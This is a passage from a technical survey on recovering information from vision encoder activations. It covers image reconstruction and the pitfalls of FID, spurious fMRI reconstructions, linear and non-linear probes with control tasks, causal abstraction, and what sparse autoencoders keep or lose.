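FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The formula does not depend on which reconstruction belongs to which original. If you shuffled copies of 50,000 test photographs and presented them as the reconstructions, the FID would be zero, the best possible score, even though almost all of them would show the wrong scene.

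Zheng and colleagues use reconstruction FID as their main measure of quality, but a good score can't show that their decoder recovered any particular photograph.

The shuffled photographs would score badly on PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS, which compare each image with its own original. Blau and Michaeli recommend always reporting one score that uses the original and one that doesn't.

Verifying a particular recovered image requires comparing it with the original, using a test that suits the detail in question. The test could measure the largest pixel error or, for a receipt, check whether people read the same total from both images.

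Someone who has only the activations can't make this comparison. The best they can do is test the decoder on similar photographs whose originals they have. If it gets 97 out of 100 receipt totals right, the total in a new reconstruction is probably right.

### Photographs from 1,000 logits

A classifier's logits are a hard test for a decoder because there are so few of them. Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tried to reconstruct 64 by 64 pixel photographs from logits in *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*. Their decoder was based on BigGAN, a powerful image generator at the time, and received 120 random numbers along with the logits so that it could produce different pictures from the same logits. They trained it with only an adversarial loss, using a discriminator that judged both whether a picture looked real and whether it fitted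 the logits.

Many of the reconstructions could pass for the originals at a glance. Colours, textures and backgrounds were mostly right, but the exact positions of objects, the number of dogs or hockey players, and whether a scene faced left or right were often wrong. Reconstructions from Inception-V3, one of the classifiers, often looked more like real photographs than those from ResNet-152, but they resembled the originals less. One reconstruction showed a red T-shirt as purple, with a different design.

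The logits must have supplied some of the detail. Reconstructions of misclassified photographs still looked like the originals, which is hard to explain if the decoder was only producing a typical member of the predicted category. The decoder for an adversarially trained ResNet-152 also worked fairly well on small pictures of clothes and handwritten digits, although neither the decoder nor the classifier had been trained on those datasets.

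The same decoder did much worse on photographs that Teterwak and colleagues had rotated by 90 degrees. Textures such as brushwood came out fairly well, but animals were badly distorted. Animals in the training photographs are nearly always upright, so the distortion may have come from either the classifier or the decoder.

Teterwak and colleagues also ran a small test in which four people chose, for 64 images, which of two reconstructions was closer to the original. With the same classifier, participants preferred the new decoder to Dosovitskiy and Brox's older method 87.5% of the time. The older method had a slightly better LPIPS score (0.309 compared with 0.314), which Teterwak and colleagues think is because its training loss was very similar to LPIPS. A score is weaker evidence when the decoder was trained on a similar measure.

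### Convincing pictures from shuffled brain scans

Some of the clearest evidence that detail supplied by a prior can be mistaken for recovered detail comes from neuroscience. In these experiments, people look at photographs in an fMRI scanner, which records activity in thousands of small blocks of brain tissue called voxels. A model called a translator predicts a network's activations from the voxel values, and a generator turns the predictions into a picture. Activations taken directly from a network don't need a translator, but the generator can still add detail that looks recovered.

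In *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024) re-examined StableDiffusionReconstruction and Brain-Diffuser, two methods that had produced realistic pictures using CLIP and a text-to-image generator. In the original StableDiffusionReconstruction work, researchers generated five pictures for each photograph and showed the one most similar to the original. Shirakawa and colleagues repeated this after shuffling each voxel's values among the test photographs, so the scans contained no information about which photograph the person had seen. The selected pictures still looked convincing.

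Choosing the best of five reconstructions requires comparing them with the original, so the choice adds information about the original. It adds at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits per picture, but that can be enough to pick out the right kind of picture if the generator produces only a few kinds.

In *Phantom Evidence*, Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026) assess convincing pictures with a likelihood ratio, which divides the probability of a convincing picture when recovery has worked by the probability of one when it hasn't. Suppose a genuine recovery always looks convincing, while a picture made without any information does so one time in 50, a figure they use for illustration. The ratio for a single convincing picture is then 50. If researchers pick the best of five pictures, the chance of a convincing one without any information rises to 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%, and the ratio falls to about 10.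 With the best of 20, it falls to about 3.

The photographs themselves had little variety. They came from the Natural Scenes Dataset, which has about 30,000 scans per person, but they formed only about 40 clusters with themes such as giraffes, aeroplanes and tennis. Many test photographs also closely resembled training photographs. Shirakawa and colleagues ran several tests to find out how much the methods depended on this:

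- They checked whether the CLIP activations predicted from a scan were closer to those of the correct test photograph than to those of any of the 8,859 training photographs. This was true in almost 0% of cases. Predictions of VGG19's middle layers did moderately well.
- They removed a whole cluster, such as skiing, from the training set. The predictions for test photographs from the missing cluster often matched the right cluster 0% of the time, when random guessing would give 2.5%.
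- They switched to Deeprecon, a dataset whose test categories don't appear in its training set. The pictures still looked realistic but were much less accurate. When people had looked at simple geometric shapes, the methods produced realistic pictures that looked very different from the shapes.
- They gave the generators the true activations instead of predictions from scans. The pictures had the right subject but still didn't look much like the originals.

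An older method, iCNN, did better in the last two tests. It predicts VGG19 activations and searches for an image that matches them.

Shirakawa and colleagues trace part of the problem to the translators. A linear regression model that predicts activations y from a scan can only produce weighted sums of the activations in its training set:

ŷ = m₁y₁ + m₂y₂ + … + m_N y_N

The scan affects only the weights m. If the training activations vary in only a few directions, so do the predictions, whatever the scan contains. Shirakawa and colleagues call this output dimension collapse. In simulations with a fixed amount of training data, a model trained on few clusters never identified a new one, but with enough clusters it identified new ones as well as familiar ones. The number of clusters needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions in the activations, which suggests that variety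 matters more than the number of scans.

A popular score had made the problem hard to see. Pairwise identification measures how often a prediction is closer to the correct test photograph than to another one chosen at random. Suppose the test set has k equally large categories, and a method always gets the category right but recovers nothing else. Its expected score is

(1/k) × 0.5 + (1 − 1/k) × 1

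That is 75% with two categories and nearly 99% with 40, although the method can't tell one giraffe from another.

The concern also applies to reconstructions of pictures that people only imagine. *Seeing Without Seeing* (Zhang, Liang and Zhou, 2026) reviews that research and cites *Advancing credibility and transparency in brain-to-image reconstruction research* (2025), a reanalysis that raised the concern about one published result. An imagined picture has no original to compare the reconstruction with, so the reconstruction's realism is even more likely to mislead.

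### Controls for a sound study

The test images should differ from the training images in subject and layout, and ideally include some simple shapes, so that a decoder can't succeed by reproducing something close to a training photograph. Shirakawa and colleagues warn that CLIP and text-to-image generators have probably trained on public photograph collections, so researchers may need to make their own test images. Success on unfamiliar images is strong evidence that the decoder recovered the detail, but failure is ambiguous, as with the rotated animals.

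Researchers should also give the decoder shuffled or mismatched activations and repeat the whole procedure, including any selection of the best pictures. Whatever score remains comes from the prior, the selection or the scoring method. Swapping activations only between photographs of the same category tests whether the decoder recovers more than the category. Zhang and colleagues propose a measure for brain data based on this kind of comparison, but they haven't yet validated it.

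A finer test changes only part of the input and checks whether the reconstructed picture changes accordingly. *Neurons++* (2026) does this with brain scans by altering, removing or amplifying the signals from particular regions.

A baseline that receives only the class label, such as "giraffe", shows how well a decoder can score by drawing a typical giraffe. This baseline is often harder to beat than one given mismatched activations, because activations from a different giraffe image can lead the decoder to draw the wrong pose and background. If the full decoder scores no better than the label-only baseline, the test gives no evidence that the decoder recovered anything beyond the category.

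The strength of the prior also matters. Shirakawa and colleagues searched for images that matched the true activations of VGG19. They got reasonable results up to about layer 11 by adjusting the pixels directly, up to layer 13 with an untrained network as the prior, and up to layer 15 with a generator trained on natural images. They conclude that the network keeps much of the pixel-level information even in high layers. The layer 15 result is weaker evidence for this than the others, because the trained generator could have supplied some of the detail.

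If the decoder uses random numbers, researchers should generate several pictures from the same activations. If the characters on a number plate change from picture to picture, they are guesses, however sharp they look. When Teterwak and colleagues did this, the pose, size and position of objects changed, and scenes flipped from left to right but not upside down. A detail that stays the same could still be invented, because a decoder may always fill a gap the same way.

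If the decoder samples possible images with the correct probabilities, two images it produces from the same activations should differ from each other as much, on average, as each differs from the original. If they are much more alike than that, the decoder's samples understate the uncertainty.

Re-encoding means running the reconstruction through the encoder again and comparing the new activations with the ones the decoder received. It exposes pictures that don't fit the activations. Teterwak and colleagues tried a version of this on 500 images, checking only the predicted category. When the adversarially trained ResNet-152 had classified a photograph correctly, it put the reconstruction in the same category 54% of the time, compared with 49.3% for the ordinary ResNet-152. The mismatches are reader failures, because the largest logit determines the predicted category, so the decoder always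 had that information but often failed to carry it over into the picture.

A close match in activations doesn't prove that a reconstruction is right, because a different input, called a metamer, can produce nearly the same activations as the original. In the single-pixel case, 0 and 1 give the same activations, so a wrong guess matches as well as a right one. *HalluGen* (2025) describes a similar problem in image restoration, where some false details still fit the measurements closely. To detect a metamer, researchers have to compare something that the encoder's output leaves out, such as the pixels or an earlier layer's activations, which usually requires the original photograph.

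## What probes read out

A probe predicts only one property of the input, such as the distance to a wall or the make of the camera, whereas a decoder has to produce a whole picture and fill in any details the activations don't determine. To train a probe, researchers run many labelled images through a frozen encoder and fit a small model that predicts the label from the activations. They then test it on new images.

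### How a probe works

The simplest kind is a linear probe. To predict a continuous quantity y, it multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

ŷ = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

Here h₁ to h_d are the activations, w₁ to w_d are the weights and b is a constant. Training chooses the weights and constant that minimize the squared difference between ŷ and the true y, usually with a penalty on large weights. In the toy layer that stored the sum of brightness and contrast, 8, and their difference, 2, weights of ½ on both activations give the brightness, 5. A linear probe can therefore find a property that no single activation represents.

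The usual score is R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the probe's mean squared error to the variance of y. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always predicts the average of y scores 0. To predict a category instead of a quantity, a linear probe calculates one weighted sum per category and picks the category with the highest sum.

A non-linear probe is a small neural network with at least one hidden layer between the activations and its prediction. Suppose an activation h is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and the probe has to predict its absolute value, |h|. The best linear probe predicts the average every time, so its R² is 0. A non-linear probe with two hidden units can reach an R² of 1 by computing ReLU(h) + ReLU(−h), which equals |h|.

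### Present information and usable information

In that example the activation completely determines the property, yet a linear probe gets nothing from it. Mutual information can't express this, because it assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, propose a measure that depends on the reader. They first choose a family V of allowed readers, such as all linear probes. The usable information, or V-information, that X holds about Y is then

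I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

Both terms measure surprise, which is −log₂ of the probability that a reader assigns to the correct answer. H_V(Y | ∅) is the lowest average surprise that any reader in V can achieve without X as input, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average surprise achievable with X as input.

Suppose half of a set of photographs show indoor scenes. Without the activations, a reader can at best assign each answer a probability of 50%, for a surprise of 1 bit. If the best linear probe always assigns the correct answer a probability of 90%, its surprise is about 0.15 bits, so the activations hold about 0.85 bits that a linear probe can use. If V includes every possible reader, V-information equals mutual information. For linear probes that predict a continuous quantity with a fixed amount of uncertainty, it equals R² times the variance of that quantity.

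Processing can't raise mutual information (the data-processing inequality), but it can raise V-information. Xu and colleagues give the example of intercepted messages in code. The messages may fully determine the enemy's plans, but a reader who can't break the code learns nothing from them until someone decrypts them. A reader with unlimited computing power would learn nothing new from the decryption. A probe's hidden layer also makes information easier to use, on a small scale, when it turns h into |h|, and so do the layers of an encoder.

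### Traces of compression and cameras

Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, used linear probes to look for properties that have little to do with what a picture shows. They tested 47 frozen encoders, each of which turns an image into one vector of 384 to 2,048 numbers. Some were trained on images with category labels, some on images alone (self-supervised, such as DINOv2), and some on images with captions, such as CLIP.

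One set of tests used ImageNet photographs processed in slightly different ways, with a probe trained to identify which way had been used. The six JPEG options, for example, combined three quality settings with two ways of storing colour. Many of these differences are hard or impossible to see. Another set used 356,459 photographs collected from Flickr, along with the camera data stored in the files.

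| What the probe predicted | Options | Accuracy by guessing | Accuracy of caption-trained encoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG setting | 6 | 16.7% | Over 80% for the better ones |
| Amount of sharpening | 3 | 33.3% | Over 80% for the better ones |
| Amount of resizing | 3 | 33.3% | Over 80% for the better ones |
| Resizing method | 4 | 25% | Well above guessing for the best |
| Camera manufacturer | 9 | 11.1% | Over 20% for all, over 30% for some |

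Caption-trained encoders generally kept the strongest traces of processing, followed by some label-trained ones, mostly those with a convolutional design called ConvNeXt. Self-supervised encoders generally kept the weakest. The groups differed less in how strongly they kept traces of the camera.

The subjects of the photographs can explain only part of the camera results. People who photograph birds, for example, tend to own particular lenses. To control for this, Ramos and colleagues covered the central 95% of each image, leaving too little for the encoders to recognise the subject. They also made sure that no photographer appeared in both the training and the test set. Accuracy was higher without the mask, so the subject does provide some information about the camera.

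This is the clearest case of encoders keeping information that their task didn't require, since you can match a photograph with the caption "a dog on a beach" without knowing its JPEG quality. Self-supervised training often changes the colours of images or blurs them, and rewards the network for ignoring the change. Ramos and colleagues suspected that this was why self-supervised encoders kept less of this information. When they trained a CLIP-style encoder with similar changes, the processing traces became much harder to read, and the camera traces somewhat harder. But SigLIP, which wasn't trained this way, keeps less information about JPEG settings than other caption-trained encoders, so this can't be the full explanation.

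The traces also interfere with searching for images by their content. Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. They gave each encoder one photograph from a pair and looked for the most similar vector in a collection that included the other. With every encoder, the search returned the wrong scene more often when the rest of the collection came from the same type of camera as the photograph being searched with. An encoder that was almost always right when the rest came from the other type of camera could be right less than 85% of the time when they came from the same type.

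JPEG settings had a similar effect on classification. Ramos and colleagues classified each test image by the categories of its nearest neighbours. They gave images from the wrong categories the same JPEG setting as the test image, and images from the right category a different setting. This lowered accuracy most for caption-trained encoders. When they assigned the settings at random, which is more realistic, accuracy was only slightly lower than with a single setting for all images.

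A pooled vector can therefore hold a trace of compression that nobody can see, even though it has far too few numbers to hold the whole picture. It may not hold the characters on a number plate, though. Compression affects the whole image, so an encoder can detect it from many small areas at once, while the plate occupies only one of them.

### Depth, position and colour

Researchers often probe for depth, one of many scene properties that vary continuously. In the usual set-up, described in *Efficient Universal Perception Encoder* (2026), a single linear layer predicts depth from a frozen encoder's patch tokens. The training and test images come from NYUv2, a collection of indoor scenes with measured distances.

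*Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026) uses such a probe to compare ways of training vision transformers of the same size. The standard method hides random patches and trains the network to predict their content, and the probe's typical depth error with that encoder was 0.474 metres. Another version also hid the patches that contain the edges of objects and trained the network to predict where those edges run, which lowered the error to 0.443 metres. Hiding the edge patches without training the network to predict the edges didn't help (0.481 metres). None of these encoders had trained on depth, so how well a linear probe can read out one property can depend on whether the network was trained to predict another.

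The encoder accounts for only part of the 44-centimetre error, at most. Some of the error comes from the image itself, because a photograph of a doll's house can look just like one of a real room. Some of the rest may come from the probe failing to read out information that the encoder kept.

Position is easier to study in artificial scenes because the exact coordinates are known. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, drew scenes with four people and two animals and tried to predict their 12 coordinates from one pooled vector of DINOv3. The average R² was 0.88. If an object is equally likely to be anywhere across a picture 224 pixels wide, that corresponds to a typical error of about 22 pixels, which is accurate enough to tell roughly where someone is standing but much too coarse to redraw the scene.

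The direction from one object to another needs less precision. According to *Sophon* (2026), linear probes on DINOv2 and SigLIP identified it correctly about 85% of the time, mostly from the middle layers. Results from probes for a patch's own position need more cautious interpretation, because a vision transformer receives a code for each patch's position along with its pixels. *What DINO saw* (2026) provides a useful check by including position probes on white noise, which contains no objects to locate.

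Broad colour categories are easy to read from activations. In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026), probes detected the presence of six colours with at least 99.6% accuracy on test images, using the activations that three vision-language models pass to their language model. But a probe that can separate colours as different as red and blue may still miss a small change in shade.

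*Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) compares how encoders arrange colours with the gradual transitions people see between colours. All eleven encoders showed some of this structure in their early layers. MAE, which learns by filling in missing patches, preserved it best in later layers. On pictures of shaded spheres, MAE's agreement with people was 0.67, compared with 0.58 for DINOv2 and 0.56 for CLIP.

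In *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?*, Ehab, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2026) looked at finer colour differences without training a probe. They sampled 500 colours around each of 18 reference colours, half of them within the range that people can't distinguish from the reference. They then took the 250 colours whose vectors were closest to the reference's vector and measured their overlap with that range. The best of about 50 encoders scored 0.22 out of 1, which is hard to interpret because choosing 250 colours at random should score about 0.33 by the formula they give. In any case, a trained probe could still tell apart two shades with very similar vectors.

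A colour probe can also be right without using the colour in the picture. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) points out that a probe may predict "yellow" because the activations identify a banana. A probe, like a decoder, can have a prior, so a fair test of colour would include objects in unusual colours, such as blue bananas.

### Did the probe do the work?

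A large network trained on raw pixels may estimate depth very well, but nobody would conclude that the pixel values represent depth. Similarly, a powerful probe's success doesn't show that the activations represent the property it predicts. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if an encoding loses no information, a strong enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it.

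If the claim is only that depth can still be recovered from the activations, it doesn't matter whether the encoder or the probe calculated it, because the activations were the probe's only input. The objection is much stronger against the claim that the encoder itself calculated the depth, or uses it for anything.

Hewitt and Liang propose a check called a control task. They trained probes on activations from ELMo, a 2018 language model, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Because these labels are random, a probe has to memorise them. They define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the control task.

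| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large non-linear probe did almost as well on meaningless labels as on real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real labels is weak evidence that ELMo represents grammar. Shrinking the hidden layer to ten units made memorising harder and barely reduced accuracy on the real task. Dropout, which randomly switches off some of a probe's inputs or units during training, is a popular way to restrain probes, but it did not reliably help.

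*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption, used in control tasks, that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. The labels depend on the word, and the activations may make the word very easy to identify. Low selectivity could therefore partly reflect the activations.

Photographs raise another difficulty, because words recur and photographs generally don't. If each photograph gets its own random label, no probe can predict the labels of new photographs, however much it can memorise. One way around this would be to give a random label to each category, so that all giraffes share one. For continuous quantities, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffles the correct values among the examples and reports

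1 − (probe's error / error with shuffled values)

If a depth probe is off by 0.44 metres and a probe trained on shuffled depths is off by 1.1 metres, the result is 0.6, meaning that the first probe's error is 60% smaller. On new photographs, this mainly measures how much better the probe is than guessing.

An untrained encoder is a more demanding comparison. When Kutluozen and colleagues gave DINOv3 random weights, linear probes still predicted the positions with an average R² of 0.33, or 0.66 after they tuned the probes' penalty on large weights. This is possible because, if a layer computes enough random non-linear functions of its input, some weighted sum of them will approximate almost any smooth property of that input. Random layers therefore need not destroy information about position, which is useful for anyone trying to recover a picture.

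To find out what training adds, Kutluozen and colleagues also did the reverse, predicting the activations from the 12 coordinates. The coordinates accounted for 18% of the variance in the trained encoder's pooled vector and 2% in the untrained one's. So training makes position more prominent, but most of the variation comes from something else or depends on position nonlinearly.

They then trained probes on scenes in one drawing style and tested them on another, this time using the average of the patch tokens. The correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65. So a probe's score on the kind of images it was trained on can overstate how well it would do on others.

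### The non-linear representation dilemma

Changing the activations and watching what happens to the output seems like a way out of this argument, because it tests what the network uses. Causal abstraction is a method of this kind. It starts with a guess about the algorithm that a network follows, and tests the guess like this:

1. Run the network on two inputs and rewrite the activations of one layer with a reversible function, called an alignment map.
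2. Take the numbers that supposedly hold one of the algorithm's variables and swap in those from the other input.
3. Reverse the map and run the rest of the network.
4. Check whether the output is what the algorithm would give after the same swap.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that the test becomes trivial if the alignment map can be any reversible function. Under their assumptions, for any network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task, some reversible map makes the two match. The most important assumption is that no two inputs produce the same activations at any layer, which Nikolaou and colleagues proved for almost all language models with exact arithmetic. An unrestricted map can then, in effect, identify the input from its activations and arrange the numbers to suit the algorithm. The proof also assumes, among other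 things, that each layer can lead to every possible output.

In one experiment, Pythia language models read a sentence in which one of two named people gives something away, and had to complete it with the name of the other. With a non-linear map, untrained models passed the swapping test 100% of the time, although they couldn't do the task at all. A linear map came close to a perfect score only after the model had learned the task.

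The non-linear maps worked on new sentences but failed when the names in those sentences were also new, so they must have depended heavily on particular names. This is one reason to test any probe on images that differ from its training set. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that anyone could find a suitable map from a reasonable number of examples, only that one exists.

Sutter and colleagues call the problem a dilemma because a linear map can miss whatever the network stores in a non-linear form, while an unrestricted map can find almost anything. They know of no principled way to choose a point in between. For an encoder without collisions, it is therefore more useful to know how simple the map can be and whether it still works on unfamiliar inputs, since the fact that some map can extract a property is uninformative.

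### A list of properties is not a picture

The JPEG probe has six possible outputs, so it gives at most 2.6 bits. A thousand probes, each with a thousand possible outputs, would give at most about 10,000 bits, less than 1% of what a 224 by 224 image file contains. Someone also has to think of every property in advance. A list for a portrait might include the sitter's age, eye colour and head angle, and still leave out what makes the smile look forced. Any difference in a picture may matter, so no finite list of named properties is sure to cover everything that does.

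A set of linear probes, one for each of the 150,528 colour values in a 224 by 224 image, is a linear decoder, and its output needs the same checks as any other reconstruction.

When a probe fails to read out a property, the activations may still encode it. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports linear probes that could estimate an object's volume fairly well from the average of an encoder's patch tokens, but never got the full distribution of its colours exactly right. The probes had only 100 training objects, and averaging the tokens may have removed some of the detail. Requiring an exact match is also a strict test, since a probe that got each of five colour amounts right half the time, independently of the others, would get all five right only about 3% of the time.

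In *GeoDANO* (2025), linear probes on several encoders, including DINOv2 and SigLIP, recognised most shapes but not the angle between two lines. Suppose an encoder stores the directions of the lines, a and b, as their sines and cosines. The angle between them then follows from

cos(a − b) = cos a · cos b + sin a · sin b

A linear probe can add activations but can't multiply them by each other, so it would fail to recover the angle even though the activations determine it exactly. A probe with a hidden layer could learn to approximate the two products and get the angle from the same activations.

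## What sparse autoencoders and verbal descriptions keep

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't need anyone to choose a property in advance. Researchers train it on a large collection of unlabeled activation vectors to rewrite each one as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each dictionary entry is called a latent, and its strength on an input is the amount of its direction in the sum. Researchers then look at the images on which a latent fires (has a strength above zero) and try to name what those images have in common.

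JPEG also represents each block of pixels as a weighted sum of patterns, but it always uses the same 64. An SAE learns its directions from the data and usually has thousands of them.

### How the dictionary works

Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, give the equations for the basic version. An encoder turns the activation vector x into a list of strengths z, and a decoder turns the strengths back into a vector x̂:

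z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of the matrix W_dec is the direction of one latent. Training minimises

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up all the strengths, so it pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets how hard it pushes. A common variant drops the penalty and uses a fixed rule:

z = TopK(W_enc x)

This keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero.

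The toy layer stored the sum of brightness and contrast, 8, and their difference, 2. A good dictionary for it has a brightness direction, (1, 1), and a contrast direction, (1, −1). With strengths of 5 and 3, the sum is 5 · (1, 1) + 3 · (1, −1) = (8, 2), so the SAE rebuilds the activations and separates the two properties. If the TopK rule allows only one latent, the SAE keeps the brightness and rebuilds the vector as (5, 5), which gives a contrast of 0.

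The usual measure of the damage is the fraction of variance unexplained:

FVU = E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

Here x̄ is the average activation vector. An FVU of 0 means the SAE reconstructs the activations perfectly, and an FVU of 1 means it does no better than always outputting x̄. Many papers report 1 − FVU instead and call it the variance explained.

### Separating the SAE's losses from the network's

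If an SAE has no latent for the characters on a number plate, the network may have discarded the characters before the SAE's input, or the activations may still contain them and the SAE may have left them out. These two losses are easy to confuse because the list of latents looks the same in both cases.

The information the SAE loses is much easier to study than the information the network loses, because anyone with the SAE has both the activations, x, and their reconstruction, x̂. Adding the residual, x − x̂, back to x̂ restores the activations exactly. If a probe can read the plate from x but an equally well-trained probe can't read it from x̂, the SAE has removed it, or at least made it harder to read.

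A low FVU doesn't rule out such a loss. In the earlier map that kept x₁ and multiplied x₂ by 0.001, x₂ accounts for only a millionth of the variance, so an SAE that dropped x₂ would still explain 99.9999% of it. Fine detail in a late layer may also account for very little variance, and using a latent to represent it would then barely reduce the squared error that the SAE is trained to minimise.

It also helps to count the bits. Olson and colleagues trained SAEs on a large version of DINOv2 with 1,536 numbers per vector, and the smallest of these SAEs had 12,288 latents. With k = 32, one of the settings they tried, the count looks like this:

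| Code | Bits |
|---|---|
| Activation vector, 1,536 numbers at 16 bits each | 24,576 |
| Which 32 latents fired, and their strengths at 16 bits each | 829 |
| Which 32 latents fired | 317 |

Even at k = 256, the largest setting, the code can hold only about 5,900 bits, or 24% of the original. The dimension argument also applies. With k = 32, a TopK SAE reduces 1,536 numbers to 32 as long as the same 32 latents remain the largest, so if the vectors can vary freely, some different vectors must get the same code. This would happen even if the encoder never gave two different inputs the same vector.

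Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) work because real activation vectors don't vary freely. An SAE with a small error on typical images may therefore have a much larger error on unusual ones.

### What latents track in vision models

Olson and colleagues trained SAEs on one pooled vector per image, from DINOv2, CLIP and ResNet, using ImageNet's 1.2 million training photographs. They then compared linear classifiers trained on the strengths of the latents with ones trained on the original vectors. Each cell gives the accuracy with the original vector, then with the latents.

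| Encoder | ImageNet photographs | Pencil sketches | Paintings, cartoons and other art |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 83.2% / 83.8% | 62.2% / 63.4% | 75.2% / 66.3% |
| CLIP | 79.7% / 81.9% | 53.5% / 53.8% | 57.5% / 55.8% |
| ResNet | 80.1% / 78.3% | 28.8% / 25.4% | 27.3% / 23.2% |

Where accuracy rose, the SAE must have made the category easier for a linear classifier to use, since processing can't add information about the image. Sparsity seems to matter, because SAEs trained without the sparsity penalty did about as well as the original vectors.

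DINOv2's drop of nine percentage points on art is harder to explain. The SAE learned its dictionary from photographs, so it may lack directions for brush strokes or flat areas of ink. Alternatively, the information may have survived, but the classifier, which was trained only on photographs, may have relied on latents that fire differently on paintings.

Many of the latents that Olson and colleagues describe respond to particular kinds of things. They looked for latents that fire on a whole group of related ImageNet categories and on nothing else. In one late layer of DINOv2, 90 latents matched such a group exactly. The groups included sharks and rays, whales, woodwind instruments and warships. Across all 40 layers, 479 of the 491,520 latents had a nearly perfect match, compared with only 6 of 491,520 random directions and none of the encoder's 61,440 original activations.

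This shows that SAEs find meaningful directions that are hard to find in other ways. It is weaker evidence about colour, texture or position, because the test only counts ImageNet categories. In an earlier layer, many latents fired on large numbers of dissimilar categories. Some of these may track background colour or lighting, and the test would score them as failures.

Besides classifying images from their latents, researchers often test an SAE by replacing x with x̂ in the network and running the remaining layers. If the output barely changes, the SAE has kept what those layers use, but that may be very little of what x contains. In the reversible classifier by Jacobsen and colleagues, for example, an SAE could pass this test by keeping only what determines the logits, and still lose the information needed to reconstruct the image.

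A pixel decoder gives a more direct answer:

1. Train one decoder to reconstruct photographs from the original patch tokens, x.
2. Train another of the same design to reconstruct them from the SAE's version, x̂.
3. Compare both sets of reconstructions with the photographs.

A fair comparison needs separate decoders for x and x̂. Like the decoders that Du and colleagues tested on unfamiliar layers, one trained only on x might fail on x̂ simply because x̂ looks slightly different. A third decoder, trained on the residual, could show whether the encoder or the SAE lost the missing detail. If it can reconstruct the characters on a number plate, for example, the SAE lost them.

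### A colour wheel with eight latents

An SAE can easily represent a category such as whales, because a latent can fire for whales and stay at zero for everything else. Continuous quantities such as hue are harder to represent. Hue runs in a circle from red through yellow, green and blue back to red. If an encoder stores hue along a circle in its activations, that circle is a feature manifold, a curved set of activations along which a continuous quantity varies.

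Suppose the circle has radius 1 and lies in two dimensions, and the SAE has N latents whose directions are evenly spaced around it. If only one latent can fire, the best choice is the nearest one, with a strength of cos δ, where δ is the angle between the hue and the latent's direction. The squared error is then sin² δ. Averaged over all hues, it is

½ − (N / 4π) · sin(2π / N) ≈ π² / (3N²)

| Latents | Mean squared error with one active | Hue if you know only which latent fired |
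|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.182 | Within 45° |
| 8 | 0.050 | Within 22.5° |
| 24 | 0.0057 | Within 7.5° |
| 32 | 0.0032 | Within 5.6° |

With eight latents, the SAE already explains 95% of the variance. But on the colour wheel in most graphics software, red is at 0° and orange is at 30°, so the latent's name alone doesn't distinguish pure red from a colour most of the way to orange.

If two neighbouring latents can fire together, the error disappears. For example, latents at 0° and 45° with strengths of 0.811 and 0.246 sum exactly to a hue at 10°. The same works for any point on the circle, because every point lies between two neighbouring directions and is a mixture of the two.

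Splitting a continuous quantity among several latents therefore doesn't have to lose information, as long as you keep how strongly each one fired. If all you know is that the latents at 0° and 45° fired, the hue could be anywhere between them, and a guess of 22.5° could be wrong by as much as 22.5°. Summarising an image as a list of named latents, such as "red, orange, shiny", loses the exact hue in this way, even though the SAE's output contained it.

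Strengths are useful even when only one latent fires. On a circle of known radius, a strength of 0.95 means the hue is about 18° to one side or the other of the latent's direction, so a non-linear decoder could narrow the hue to two candidates. The SAE's own decoder can't do this because it only multiplies the direction by the strength.

### Why an SAE may spend too many latents on one circle

In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained small SAEs on points from such a circle. As the number of latents rose from 4 to 8 to 24, each latent fired on a shorter arc, a pattern they call tiling, and the total loss kept falling slightly.

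Four latents, pointing right, left, up and down, can already reconstruct every point exactly, so the further improvement from extra latents comes from a lower sparsity penalty. A point at 45° needs a strength of 0.71 on each of two of the four latents, for a total of 1.41, but a single latent pointing at 45° needs a strength of only 1. Averaged over the circle, exact reconstruction takes a total strength of 1.27 with four latents and about 1.006 with 24.

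This could harm the rest of the dictionary. Michaud and colleagues treat training as a choice of how many latents, nᵢ, to give each feature i, where a feature is anything the activations represent. The total loss is

Σ pᵢ Lᵢ(nᵢ)

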